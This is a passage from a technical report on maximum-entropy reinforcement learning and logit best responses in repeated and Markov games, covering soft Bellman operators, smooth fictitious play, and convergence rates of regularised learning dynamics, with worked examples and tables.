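where 1ᵢ is 1 if the player has just used action i and 0 otherwise. There is no division by a probability, and if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the steps are small enough, x remains a valid strategy. In potential games the rule converges with probability one to a connected set of quantal response equilibria, at any positive temperature. Random errors in the observed payoffs don't change this, and the players need not update at the same time.

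Without the entropy term, the rule can converge to an inferior action. Each positive reward raises the probability of the action that earned it, so early luck can drive a better action's probability close to zero before the player has tried it often enough. Lamberton and colleagues had proved that this can happen even with one player and two actions, when the step size shrinks as a power of 1/t with exponent below 1. With τ > 0, the entropy term raises the relative growth rate of a rare action with probability x by about τ log(1/x), which grows without bound as x falls. If an action pays 1 less than the best and τ = 0.1, this increase outweighs the payoff disadvantage once the action's probability drops below e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000.

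## Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as a logit best response, 1987–2020

In a repeated matrix game, the value of an action is its expected payoff. If actions also change the situation the player faces next, their values include later payoffs too. A player who smooths the best response then needs a rule for whether those values should account for smoothing in later choices. Economists and reinforcement learning researchers worked out such rules for a single decision maker, mostly without reference to games.

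### Bus engines, taxi routes and robots

Harold Zurcher ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month which engines to replace. The economist John Rust wanted to infer from the company's records how Zurcher weighed the cost of an overhaul against the risk of a breakdown. Zurcher replaced engines at mileages from 82,400 to 387,300, but if only mileage mattered, the best policy would be to replace them all at the same mileage. Rust's 1987 model therefore adds a random shock to the payoff of each option every month, which Zurcher sees before choosing but the economist never sees. If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, the probability of replacing an engine is a softmax of the values of replacing and keeping it, both of which include the discounted costs of all later months.

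Policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning adjust a policy's parameters to raise the reward, and they can commit to one action too early. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) cites work by Williams in 1992 and by Mnih and colleagues in 2016 that adds an entropy bonus to prevent this. In 2006 Emanuel Todorov studied agents penalised for pushing a system away from its natural behaviour. When Kullback–Leibler divergence measures that penalty, the Bellman equation becomes linear in exp(V/τ), which makes it much easier to solve.

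In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues addressed a problem closer to Rust's with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from recorded behaviour such as drivers' routes. Without entropy, a reward of zero everywhere is a useless solution because it makes every policy optimal and so explains any behaviour. With an entropy bonus, as Geist and colleagues point out, zero reward explains only uniformly random choices, although many reward functions can still produce the same policy. The approach scales well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a version at Google Maps that fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips.

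Soft Q-learning, which Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2017 after related work by Fox and colleagues, turned the idea into a method for training agents. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward R and arriving in s′, the agent updates

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + μ[R + γτ log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/τ) − Q(s, a)].

Ordinary Q-learning uses the largest Q(s′, a′) in its target instead of the soft value. A program that explores by softmax but keeps this maximum therefore differs from soft Q-learning, although the two are the same in a repeated matrix game, where the target is only the reward.

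When a robot's actions are continuous, such as joint torques, the sum over actions becomes an integral that is hard to compute. Soft actor–critic, from 2018, avoids computing this integral by using two neural networks. One estimates the Q-values, and the other represents the policy. Training moves the policy towards the softmax of the estimated Q-values by reducing the divergence between the two distributions.

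Rawat and Rust conclude that Rust's model and soft Q-learning produce the same choice probabilities and the same kind of Bellman equation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) equates the soft value, the central quantity in these equations, with the "inclusive value" of discrete choice theory and the "Emax function" of models that follow Rust.

### The soft Bellman operator

Suppose that an agent collects, at every step, its reward plus τ times the entropy of its policy in the current state, with later steps discounted by γ. Let V(s′) be the most it can collect from the next state onwards. In state s, action a is then worth

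Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)],

and the agent chooses a distribution p over actions to maximise Σ pₐQ(s, a) + τH(p). This is the one-shot problem that the softmax solves, with Q-values in place of payoffs. The best attainable total is the soft value, so V must satisfy

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ).

The right-hand side defines the soft Bellman operator, which maps one list of state values to another. The soft-optimal policy in each state is the softmax of Q(s, a)/τ over actions. Q includes the entropy the agent expects from later choices but not the entropy of the current choice.

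Exactly one V satisfies the equation. If two lists of values, V₁ and V₂, differ by at most d in any state, the corresponding Q-values differ by at most γd, because the next state's value is multiplied by γ. The soft value rises when any Q-value rises, and adding a constant to every Q-value adds the same constant to the soft value, so the soft values also differ by at most γd. Each application of the operator therefore shrinks the largest difference to at most γ times its previous size, and repeated application leads from any starting list to the same fixed point. With γ = 0.9, every 22 rounds reduce the error at least tenfold, regardless of the temperature.

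At the fixed point, taking logarithms of the softmax gives an equation that holds for every action:

V(s) = Q(s, a) − τ log π(a | s).

Under the optimal policy, all actions have the same value after each receives a bonus that is larger the less often the policy chooses it. The same condition, with u in place of Q, identified the rest points of the Q-learning dynamics in a repeated matrix game.

The soft-optimal policy is not optimal for the original rewards. Geist and colleagues prove that the loss over a whole discounted problem is at most τ log n/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of the one-decision bound, τ log n, over all steps. With four actions, τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.014 for one decision and 1.39 for the whole problem. Rawat and Rust credit soft Q-learning with resolving the conflict between exploring and exploiting. It does keep trying every action, but at a fixed temperature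 it does so by solving a slightly different problem, and the difference grows with the planning horizon.

### Other penalties and other shocks

The contraction proof holds for any strongly convex penalty, not only negative entropy. Geist and colleagues replace −τH(p) with such a penalty, Ω(p), and define the regularised Bellman operator as the maximum over p of Σ pₐQ(s, a) − Ω(p) in each state. This maximum is the Legendre transform of Ω. It never falls when a Q-value rises, and it shifts by c when every Q-value shifts by c, so the operator is a γ-contraction and there is one optimal policy. A Tsallis entropy penalty, for example, lets the policy give poor actions zero probability.

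The framework also shows how closely the practical algorithms are related. An agent can alternate between improving its policy and running m rounds of evaluation on the improved policy. This is value iteration when m = 1 and policy iteration when m is unlimited. Haarnoja and colleagues presented soft actor–critic as policy iteration, but Geist and colleagues classify it as closer to value iteration because it updates its value estimates one step at a time. Geist and colleagues' bound on the effect of estimation errors is the same with a fixed penalty as without one, so it doesn't explain why entropy helps in practice. Researchers still use the framework, for instance in *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates* (2026).

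Hofbauer and Sandholm had shown that every smooth random shock has a matching penalty, but that some penalties have no matching shock. Mai and Jaillet (2020), in *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*, extend this result to sequential decisions. They show that problems with an entropy bonus are equivalent to problems with Gumbel shocks. Both are special cases of problems with general shocks, which are special cases of problems with general penalties. They also show that every penalty can be represented by shocks if the shocks follow whichever distribution in a given set is most favourable to the agent. That distribution can change with the Q-values, so this approach can reproduce penalties that no fixed distribution can.

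### Fix the opponents and the game becomes a decision process

A Markov game has states like a Markov decision process, but the rewards and the next state depend on the actions of several players. A player who holds a belief b about how the others act in each state can average over their actions to get an expected payoff U(s, a, b) and a probability P(s′ | s, a, b) of each next state. These two functions define a Markov decision process for that player, with the others' behavior as part of the environment.

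Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, define the smooth best response to b as the policy that maximises discounted payoff plus τ times the discounted entropy of the player's own future choices. They show that this policy exists, is unique, and results from iterating the soft Bellman operator with U and P. So the soft-optimal policy of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is a logit best response to fixed opponents.

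If there is only one state, Q(a) = U(a, b) + γV. The player's action does not affect the next round, so γV is the same for every action. It therefore cancels from the softmax for any discount factor γ, leaving probabilities proportional to exp(U(a, b)/τ). When b gives the frequencies of the opponents' past actions, this is the response in smooth fictitious play.

Actions matter for the future as soon as the opponents react to them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, take an opponent who copies the player's last move, and let the state be what the opponent is about to do. The player's payoffs and choice probabilities at τ = 0.5 are:

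| | Opponent about to cooperate | Opponent about to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cooperating | 3 | 0 |
| Payoff from defecting | 5 | 1 |
| Probability of cooperating, γ = 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Probability of cooperating, γ = 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

With γ = 0.9, a cooperative opponent next round is worth about 3.08 more to the player than a hostile one, or 2.77 discounted to the present. This exceeds the immediate gain from defecting, which is 2 in the first state and 1 in the second. A smooth fictitious player who records only how often this opponent cooperates does not learn that its own action affects what the opponent does next. Whatever the record, the player estimates that defecting yields between 1 and 2 more, so it cooperates with probability between 0.02 and 0.12.

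### What a single agent lacks

The equivalence covers one player's response at one moment. Smooth fictitious play also forms a belief by averaging the opponents' past actions, a step with no counterpart in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning agent faces an environment with fixed probabilities, so any averaging it does is to reduce noise in its estimates. A program that treats learning opponents as part of the environment is solving a decision process that changes while it learns. Garrido-Merchán classifies the claim that such a program faces a Markov decision process as an analogy that holds when the opponents' strategies are fixed but not when everyone learns at once.

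Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also has no equilibrium condition, because the solution of the soft Bellman equation is a fixed point over one agent's own future choices. Discounting guarantees that this solution is unique. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which Murphy also calls an entropy-regularised Nash equilibrium, is instead a fixed point over all players.

No such guarantee exists for players who respond to each other. In matching pennies, repeated mutual logit responses settle at the even mix only at high temperatures. The stag hunt at τ = 0.2 has three quantal response equilibria, in which each hunter chooses stag with probability of about 0.00005, 0.73 or 0.99. In all three, each hunter's policy is soft-optimal given the other's, so computing soft-optimal policies perfectly gives no basis for choosing among them.

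### Entropy along the whole path

Future entropy can change which action an agent prefers. Suppose action L gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Action R gives a reward of 0.9 and leads to a second state with four actions, each of which gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. There is no discounting, and τ = 0.1.

In the second state the agent has nothing to choose between, so it picks each action with probability ¼ and collects an entropy bonus of 0.1 · log 4 = 0.139. R is therefore worth 0.9 + 0.139 = 1.039, more than L, and the soft-optimal policy chooses it with probability

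1/(1 + exp(−0.039/0.1)) = 0.595.

If the agent applies the logit rule at each step but counts only rewards in its Q-values, R is worth 0.9 and its probability falls to 1/(1 + exp(0.1/0.1)) = 0.269. The other action is now more likely, although the temperature and the rewards have not changed.

The first number comes from counting paths. When actions have deterministic outcomes and there is no discounting, the soft-optimal agent follows each complete path with probability proportional to exp(total reward/τ). One path goes through L, with weight exp(10), and four go through R, each with weight exp(9). The four paths through R therefore have a total probability of 4/(4 + e), or about 0.595.

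In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues weighted each outcome by its probability times exp(reward/τ), a rule that fails when outcomes are random. Suppose τ = 0.1, a safe action gives a reward of 0.7, and a gamble gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. The soft-optimal agent compares 0.7 with the gamble's mean of 0.5 and gambles with probability 0.12. An agent using the 2008 rule gambles with probability 0.91, as if it could choose the outcome. Ziebart's later work avoids the problem by counting only the entropy of each action given what has happened so far.

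Several other versions of the first example look like minor changes of convention:

| How randomness enters | Value of R | Probability of R |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus at every step | 1.039 | 0.595 |
| Gumbel shocks with mean 0 at every step | 1.039 | 0.595 |
| Gumbel shocks with mean 0.058 at every step | 1.096 | 0.724 |
| Penalty at every step for divergence from an even mix | 0.9 | 0.269 |
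| Softmax at each choice, Q-values from rewards only | 0.9 | 0.269 |

The 0.058 comes from the mean of the standard Gumbel distribution, which is about 0.577 times its scale. An agent who expects such shocks receives an extra 0.058 on average for every additional decision. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that the equations for Gumbel shocks and for entropy are identical once the shocks have been shifted to mean zero. This shift changes choices in problems like this one, where some actions end the episode, but not in a problem that never ends, because there it adds the same constant to every value.

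The divergence penalty differs from the entropy bonus only by the constant τ log n, where n is the number of actions in the state. In the second state, this constant cancels the whole bonus. The result agrees with the last row in that state only because the four actions are equally good.

The entropy bonus also rewards an agent for prolonging an episode. At τ = 0.1, one more step with four equally valued actions adds 0.139 to the return, so an undiscounted agent would accept a small penalty to avoid finishing. If a programmer lists the same action four times under different names, the bonus raises the value of the state where that action is available.

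Whether path entropy makes sense depends on what the randomness stands for. Rust's Zurcher will see next month's shocks before acting on them, so he benefits from having more options next month. The best of four independent mean-zero shocks of scale 0.1 is 0.139 on average. If the randomness stands for mistakes, a player gains nothing from the chance to make more of them later. If it stands for exploration, a designer may want an agent that keeps its options open, but the method adds this preference whether or not the designer wants it.

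Game theorists took the second view when they extended QRE to sequential games. In the version that McKelvey and Palfrey published in 1998, a player applies the logit rule separately at each decision point, using the payoffs expected given everyone's later, noisy choices, with no bonus for the noise. For a single player, this gives R a probability of 0.269. One can instead write the sequential game as a one-shot game over complete plans and apply the logit rule to those, but the answer then depends on how one lists the plans. If each plan must specify which of the four later actions the player would take even after choosing L, there are four plans with L, each with payoff 1, and four with R, each with payoff 0.9, so R again has probability 0.269. If one merges plans with the same consequences, only one plan with L remains, and the probability of R is 0.595.

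Papers that connect the two fields can miss this distinction. Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026), who present the traffic simulation method *EvoQRE*, define a logit QRE in Markov games using Q-values that contain only rewards. They then state that the soft-optimal policy coincides with the logit best response. That is true if the response uses soft Q-values or if there is only one state, but the example above shows that it is false under their definition.

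The older entropy bonus in policy gradients raises the same issue. Many programs add the entropy of the current choice to each update but leave it out of the returns they predict. If such a program has a separate set of probabilities for every state, it can converge only to a policy that is a softmax of reward-only Q-values in each state, so it would choose R with probability 0.269. Geist and colleagues derive the gradient for the full objective and note that it may differ from the usual one for this reason. Two programs with "entropy regularisation" and τ = 0.1 can therefore learn different policies.

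### Averaging through divergence penalties

Single-agent methods do have something that resembles the averaging in fictitious play. It appears when the penalty measures the distance from the agent's previous policy. At update k, let Qₖ be the current Q-value estimates in some state and πₖ the policy in use. The new policy maximises

Σ pₐQₖ(a) − κD(p, πₖ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and κ is its weight. The solution multiplies each old probability by exp(Qₖ(a)/κ) and rescales. Starting from a uniform policy and applying the rule k times gives

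πₖ₊₁(a) proportional to exp((Q₁(a) + … + Qₖ(a))/κ).

The agent stores only its latest policy, but that policy is a softmax of the average of all past Q-values, at temperature κ/k. In online prediction, this is follow-the-regularised-leader with a fixed learning rate of 1/κ. The same update can be described as mirror descent, which penalises distance from the last policy, or as dual averaging, which uses the accumulated Q-values. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) derives reinforcement learning algorithms from both descriptions.

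An agent can use both penalties at once and maximise Σ pₐQₖ(a) + τH(p) − κD(p, πₖ). Setting the slopes equal across actions gives

log πₖ₊₁(a) = (Qₖ(a) + κ log πₖ(a))/(τ + κ) + a constant.

Write α for τ/(τ + κ). Then τ log π moves a fraction α of the way towards the latest Q-values at each update, apart from a constant that the softmax ignores. So the new policy is a softmax, at temperature τ, of an average in which older Q-values fade by a factor of 1 − α per update. If κ grows in the right way, they don't fade:

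| Weight on entropy | Weight on divergence at update k | Q-values in the softmax | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ | 0 | the latest | τ |
| 0 | κ | average of all k, equal weights | κ/k |
| τ | κ | average with fading weights | τ |
| τ | (k − 1)τ | average of all k, equal weights | τ |

In a repeated matrix game, let Qₖ be the payoffs of the player's actions against the opponents' latest moves. With two players, the last row is exactly smooth fictitious play, and the row above it is smooth fictitious play that gives older moves less weight. The entropy weight sets how random the response is, and the divergence weight sets how slowly the player revises it.

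In *Leverage the Average* (2020), Vieillard and colleagues analysed how this implicit averaging affects estimation errors. If each set of Q-values contains independent noise with standard deviation 1, averaging a hundred sets reduces the standard deviation to 0.1. They proved a performance bound that depends on the averaged error. The earlier bound of Geist and colleagues adds up the sizes of the errors, so positive and negative errors cannot cancel. Politex, an algorithm from 2019, accumulates Q-values explicitly. It runs one policy for a while, estimates its Q-values, adds them to a running total, and uses the softmax of the total as the next policy.

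The two penalties also affect the final policy differently. A fixed entropy bonus permanently reduces the original reward the agent earns at each step, whereas the penalty for moving away from the previous policy disappears as the policy stops changing. Geist and colleagues show that the divergence terms in their proof largely cancel from one update to the next, leaving at most κ log n in each state, regardless of the number of updates. Without estimation errors, the average loss over K updates, measured in the original rewards, therefore falls in proportion to 1/K.

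Averaging occurs only if the reference policy is updated along with the agent. A common objective for training language models penalises divergence from a fixed reference, usually the model before this stage of training. *Advantage Matching* (2026) writes the penalty as a discounted sum over the sequence of actions, so it accumulates along the path as the entropy bonus does. The solution is the reference policy reweighted by exp(Q/κ), which does not depend on earlier Q-values. If the reference is uniform, the problem is the same as the entropy-regularised one, up to the constant τ log n per step. *Magnetic mirror descent*, a later method for games, combines a fixed reference with one that is updated.

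The argument that the original optimum survives fails in games. With τ = 0, the divergence penalty makes players add up past Q-values without discounting any of them, and in matching pennies their strategies circle the equal mix even in the limit of small steps. A single agent's averaged Q-values converge because they all describe the same environment, but in a game the older ones describe opponents who have since changed.

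With more than one state, averaging past Q-values is also no longer the same as responding to the opponents' average behaviour. Suppose that a player earns 1 only if the opponent cooperates in two successive states, and that the opponent cooperates in both states in every other episode and in neither state in the rest. The player's past Q-values for attempting this average ½. A fictitious player who records the opponent's behaviour in each state separately finds that the opponent cooperates half the time in each, treats the two as independent, and expects ½ · ½ = ¼.

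## Joining the two in games with changing states, 2018–2026

Smooth fictitious play, which averages the opponents' behaviour, has no states, and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning treats the opponents as fixed. In a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, the state changes and the opponents may change their behaviour too. Each player can deal with both by recording what the others do in each state and responding with the soft-optimal policy against that record. The learners studied by Wang and Wu do roughly this, with beliefs restricted to a finite grid, but the convergence proofs for smooth fictitious play don't cover such learners.

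### Why the one-shot rule does not carry over

The proofs assume that a player's expected payoff is linear in the player's own mixed strategy. In a Markov game, a stationary strategy sets one distribution over actions for each state, and the payoff is no longer linear in the strategy.

Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions*, say that fictitious play over whole stationary strategies need not converge, mainly because the payoff is not concave in those strategies. It isn't even quasi-concave, which would require an average of two strategies to do at least as well as the worse of them. Suppose a player picks a left or a right door, and behind each door are two buttons, one paying 1 and the other 0. One strategy goes left and would press the good button there, but the bad one behind the right door. A second strategy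 does the reverse. Each earns 1. Averaging them state by state gives a player who picks a door at random and then a button at random, earning only ½ on average.

The other difficulty is that the value of reaching a state changes while the players learn. Take a zero-sum game with two states and a discount factor γ of 0.9. In the ordinary state, the players play matching pennies for payoffs of 1 and −1. In the bonus state, the column player pays the row player 3 whatever either player does. If the players have just matched on heads in the ordinary state, the next state is the bonus state with probability 11/12. In every other case, that probability is 1/12.

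Players who know nothing about the future see ordinary matching pennies and mix evenly. But in the Nash equilibrium, the bonus state is worth 8/3 more to the row player than the ordinary one. Matching on heads raises the chance of reaching it by 10/12, which is worth 0.9 · 10/12 · 8/3 = 2. The prize for matching on heads is therefore effectively 3, and both players should show heads only one third of the time. As the players learn what the bonus state is worth, the game they are effectively playing changes, so their early records come from a different game.

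### A one-shot game at every state

Baudin and Laraki's solution builds on an idea Shapley used in 1953 to define the value of a zero-sum stochastic game. If the players agreed on what each state is worth, they would face an ordinary one-shot game in the current state. Leslie, Perkins and Xu turned this idea into a continuous-time learning process for zero-sum games in 2020. Baudin and Laraki extended that process to discrete rounds and to games with identical interests before adding smoothing.

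Let u(s) be a player's current estimate of what state s is worth, called its continuation payoff. In the auxiliary game at s, a joint action a pays the player

f(s, a) = (1 − γ)·r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·u(s′),

where r is the immediate payoff and P gives the probabilities of the next state. The factor 1 − γ puts continuation payoffs on the same scale as the payoff of a single round.

Each player keeps two running averages for every state. One, x(s), records how often each player has used each action there. The other is u(s). A round in state s then has three steps:

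1. The player works out f for each of its own actions, supposing that the others play x(s), and draws an action from the logit response, with probabilities proportional to exp(f/((1 − γ)τ)).
2. Everyone observes the actions, and x(s) moves towards them by one over the number of visits to s, as in fictitious play.
3. In every state, visited or not, u moves by a fraction β/(t + 1) towards the payoff of the average strategies in the auxiliary game, plus an entropy term (1 − γ)τh.

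Baudin and Laraki write the entropy weight as ε. This report writes it as (1 − γ)τ, so that τ remains the temperature on the original payoffs. With γ = 0.9, their ε = 0.01 corresponds to τ = 0.1. They also allow penalties other than entropy, as long as the penalty's slope becomes infinite as an action's probability goes to zero.

Players who don't know the game can estimate it. For every state and joint action, they average the payoffs they have received and count which states came next. They then use these estimates in f. The payoffs may contain random errors with mean zero and bounded variance. Smoothing is essential here because it keeps every action in use. Baudin and Laraki call this version model-free, but reinforcement learning researchers usually call a method that estimates transition probabilities model-based.

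### What the players converge to

The theorem requires the game to be ergodic, meaning that after some number of rounds every state has a positive chance of occurring, whatever the players do. It covers two-player zero-sum games, and games with any number of players in which the players' payoffs are identical or differ only by constants.

It also requires the players' entropy terms to match. In games with identical interests, every player's h is the sum of all the players' entropies. In zero-sum games, it can be the player's own entropy minus the opponent's. These choices keep the players' continuation payoffs identical in the first case and exactly opposed in the second. A player's logit response depends on another player's entropy in later states, but not in the current state, where it cancels out.

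The previous section's choice between L and R shows the effect. L paid 1, R paid 0.9 and led to a state with four equally good actions, and τ was 0.1. Suppose now that someone else chooses among those four actions:

| Entropy counted in the second state | Value of R | Probability of R |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first player's own | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| A teammate's, added | 1.039 | 0.60 |
| An opponent's, subtracted | 0.761 | 0.08 |

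A team of ordinary maximum-entropy agents, each collecting only its own entropy, therefore generally solves a different problem from the one in the theorem.

When the players have identical interests, the recorded frequencies x converge with probability one to the set of equilibria of the game with entropy included. Play may keep moving among several equilibria, but they all have the same continuation payoffs. In zero-sum games, Baudin and Laraki prove convergence only to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than Dβ by changing strategy, where D depends on the game. Averaging moves play in the auxiliary game at each state towards equilibrium, but u changes at a rate proportional to β, which keeps disturbing that equilibrium. The players must also start with matching estimates of u.

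The algorithm reduces to a familiar one in both special cases. If there is only one state, the continuation payoff again cancels from the softmax, and so do the two factors of 1 − γ. This leaves exp(r/τ), as in smooth fictitious play.

If there is only one player, x(s) records that player's past actions. At a rest point, x(s) equals the logit response, and u(s) equals the response's expected payoff plus its entropy term, which sum to (1 − γ)τ log Σ exp(f/((1 − γ)τ)). Dividing by 1 − γ gives the soft Bellman equation. A single player trivially has identical interests, so the theorem guarantees convergence to the soft-optimal policy. Unlike soft Q-learning, which moves its estimates towards the soft value, this process moves them towards the value of the player's average behaviour.

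The theorem gives no rate of convergence. In the two-state example, if both players' strategies stayed at one third heads, the error in the difference between the two continuation payoffs would shrink roughly in proportion to t^(−1.08β). Reducing the error tenfold takes about eight times as many rounds if β = 1, but more than a billion times as many if β = 0.1. Making β small to tighten the zero-sum guarantee can therefore make learning impractically slow. Baudin and Laraki suggest starting with a larger β and reducing it whenever exploitability falls below a threshold.

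### Learning from one's own payoffs

Baudin and Laraki's players must see each other's actions. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Its players observe only the state, their own actions and their own payoffs, and need not know that they have an opponent.

The method extends Leslie and Collins's individual Q-learning, in which a player divides each update by the probability of the action just played. The target is now R + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the player's estimate of the next state's value. V(s) moves towards the average Q-value under the player's current logit response, but in much smaller steps. While V is nearly constant, the players at each state face an almost fixed matrix game, in which individual Q-learning converges. The slow changes in V approximate Shapley's value iteration, where each update shrinks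 errors by a factor of γ.

In a game with 100 states and two players with ten actions each, Baudin and Laraki's players must estimate payoffs and transitions for 10,000 combinations of state and joint action, whereas each player in Sayin and colleagues' method stores 1,000 Q-values and 100 state values.

Sayin and colleagues prove that two such learners converge to a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. If the opponent's strategy settles for any other reason, the learner converges to a best response to it. At a fixed temperature, logit learners can generally reach only a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), so the temperature must fall during learning for them to reach a Nash equilibrium.

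The argument relies on every equilibrium of a zero-sum game having the same value. In games with identical interests, equilibria can have different values, and value iteration may not shrink errors. One open problem Baudin and Laraki listed was to find a method that works in both classes and needs only the player's own information. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026) give such a method in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*. Each player updates Q-values quickly, a stored strategy more slowly and state values most slowly.

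Their players move the stored strategy towards the greedy action, mixed with a small fixed probability of choosing at random, instead of using entropy. They reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error at most proportional to that probability. Convergence in these games therefore requires some form of exploration, but not the softmax formula in particular. It also requires strategies and values that change slowly enough for the players' estimates to keep up.

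### Fast convergence with a forecast

Most of these results say where learning ends but not how long it takes. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, proved fast rates for two-player zero-sum games. They begin with a player who treats the opponent's strategy y as fixed and updates its own strategy x by

x(a) proportional to x(a)^(1 − ητ) · exp(η·u(a, y)),

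where η is the learning rate and u(a, y) is the expected payoff of action a. This is the update with penalties on both entropy and divergence from the previous section. It is also smooth fictitious play with a fading memory, in which the newest observation has weight ητ.

In matching pennies, such players overshoot unless the weight on the newest observation is below 2τ²/(1 + τ²). Cen and colleagues correct this with a method called optimistic multiplicative weights. Before each round, the player assumes that the opponent will repeat its latest strategy, adds that strategy to the record a second time, and plays the logit response. After the round, the opponent's actual strategy replaces the assumed one in the record.

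The table gives the factor by which each round of matching pennies multiplies a small deviation from the even mix, calculated from the linearised updates. The deviation shrinks when the factor is below 1.

| Temperature | No forecast, η = ¼ | No forecast, best η | With forecast, η = ¼ | Guarantee for any zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1, η = ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.007 | 0.995 | 0.940 | 0.987 |
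| 0.01 | 1.028 | 0.99995 | 0.963 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 1.031 | 1 | 0.966 | none |

At τ = 0.01, halving a deviation takes 19 rounds with a forecast and about 14,000 without one, even at the best learning rate. The bottom row shows that in this game the forecast would be enough without entropy. Earlier researchers had proved that learning with forecasts converges without entropy, but only when the Nash equilibrium is unique, and at rates that can get much worse as the game grows. Entropy makes the equilibrium unique and gives a convergence rate that holds for all games.

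That rate applies to the strategies in use, not just to their averages, which is called last-iterate convergence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the QRE shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ητ per round. Starting from uniform strategies in a game with m and n actions, a divergence of δ therefore takes at most about

(1/(ητ)) · log((log m + log n)/δ)

rounds. With τ = 0.1, η = ¼ and δ = 0.001, this is about 365 rounds for 100 actions per player and 409 for a million.

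The players must lower the temperature to approximate a Nash equilibrium instead. Cen and colleagues use τ = ε/(4(log m + log n)) for a target exploitability of ε. This makes 1/τ proportional to 1/ε, so the number of rounds grows like 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors.

They also prove a regret bound of order √(T log T) over T rounds against any opponent, with a learning rate of 1/(τ(t + 1)) and a temperature chosen to suit T. At this learning rate, the player no longer discounts older rounds, and the rule becomes ordinary smooth fictitious play, except that the player counts the latest round twice.

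For Markov games, Cen and colleagues hold the continuation values fixed while nearly solving the one-shot game at every state, then update the values and repeat. This keeps each game from changing while it is being solved. Finding the soft values to accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/(τ(1 − γ)²) rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the size of the discounted payoffs and the other from the number of value updates. Finding a Nash equilibrium to the same accuracy requires a temperature τ proportional to (1 − γ)ε, because the loss from entropy adds up over time, so the total becomes 1/((1 − γ)³ε). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this total by a thousand.

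### The cost of a low temperature

Faizal and colleagues analysed players without forecasts in two-player zero-sum matrix games. In their full-information setting, the players know the payoffs and see each other's mixed strategies, and each moves a fraction β of the way towards the logit response in every round. With at most A actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1, the exploitability after K rounds is at most

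(1 − β)^K · V₁ + 2A²β/τ + 2τ log A,

where V₁ is the sum of the players' soft values at the start.

The last term is the loss from using logit responses, so τ must be of order ε. The middle term comes from overshooting, which is worse at low temperatures because the response is steeper, so β must be of order τε, or ε². The first term is what remains of the starting position. It disappears only after about 1/β rounds, so the total is of order 1/ε², up to a logarithmic factor.

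With two actions per player and ε = 0.01, splitting the error equally among the three terms gives about 6.4 million rounds, while Cen and colleagues' bound for optimistic multiplicative weights gives about 28,000.

In the minimal-information setting, players see only their own realised payoffs. Following Leslie and Collins, they update value estimates quickly and strategies slowly, dividing each value update by the probability of the action played. Low temperatures also limit exploration. At τ = 0.01, an action whose payoff is 0.2 below the best has a logit probability of at most e^(−20), about two in a billion, so a player who used the logit response directly would almost never try it. An earlier analysis of this kind of learner had produced a bound exponential in 1/ε.

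Faizal and colleagues obtain a polynomial bound because the stored strategy approaches the logit response only gradually. A player who moves a fraction β towards any other strategy keeps at least 1 − β of each action's probability. Starting from uniform, each action's probability after K rounds is at least (1 − β)^K/A. If K is (1/β) log(1/ε), this is still about ε/A, far above the logit probability. Learning can therefore finish before rare actions become too rare to measure. But the strategies must also move more slowly than the values, by a factor proportional to τ³, which makes the bound much larger:

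| Method | What each player sees | Order of rounds needed, ignoring logarithms | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues, with forecast | Expected payoff of every action | 1/ε | 2 times as many |
| Faizal and colleagues, full information | Payoff table and opponent's mixed strategy | A³/ε² | 4 times |
| Faizal and colleagues, minimal information | Own realised payoffs | A¹⁰/ε^(8 + ν), for any ν > 0 | more than 256 times |

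For two actions and ε = 0.01, the last bound exceeds 10¹⁹ rounds, ignoring constant factors. These are worst-case upper limits, and the proofs don't imply that typical games come close to them. Later results for players who see only their own payoffs are much better. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) cites a method for a broad class of zero-sum problems whose error falls like T^(−1/4), so it needs about 1/ε⁴ rounds to reach error ε. The paper also cites 2026 work by Fiegel and colleagues that uses the log-barrier to achieve optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games. Shannon entropy may therefore not be the best penalty when players have so little information.

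*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* proves that, outside zero-sum games, smoothed best-response dynamics converge when they start near a mixed equilibrium that satisfies a condition called uniform stability. This holds for every smooth, strictly convex penalty. With averaging, the distance from Nash play after T rounds falls like T^(−1/2), so reaching a distance of ε again takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

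### More players and larger state spaces

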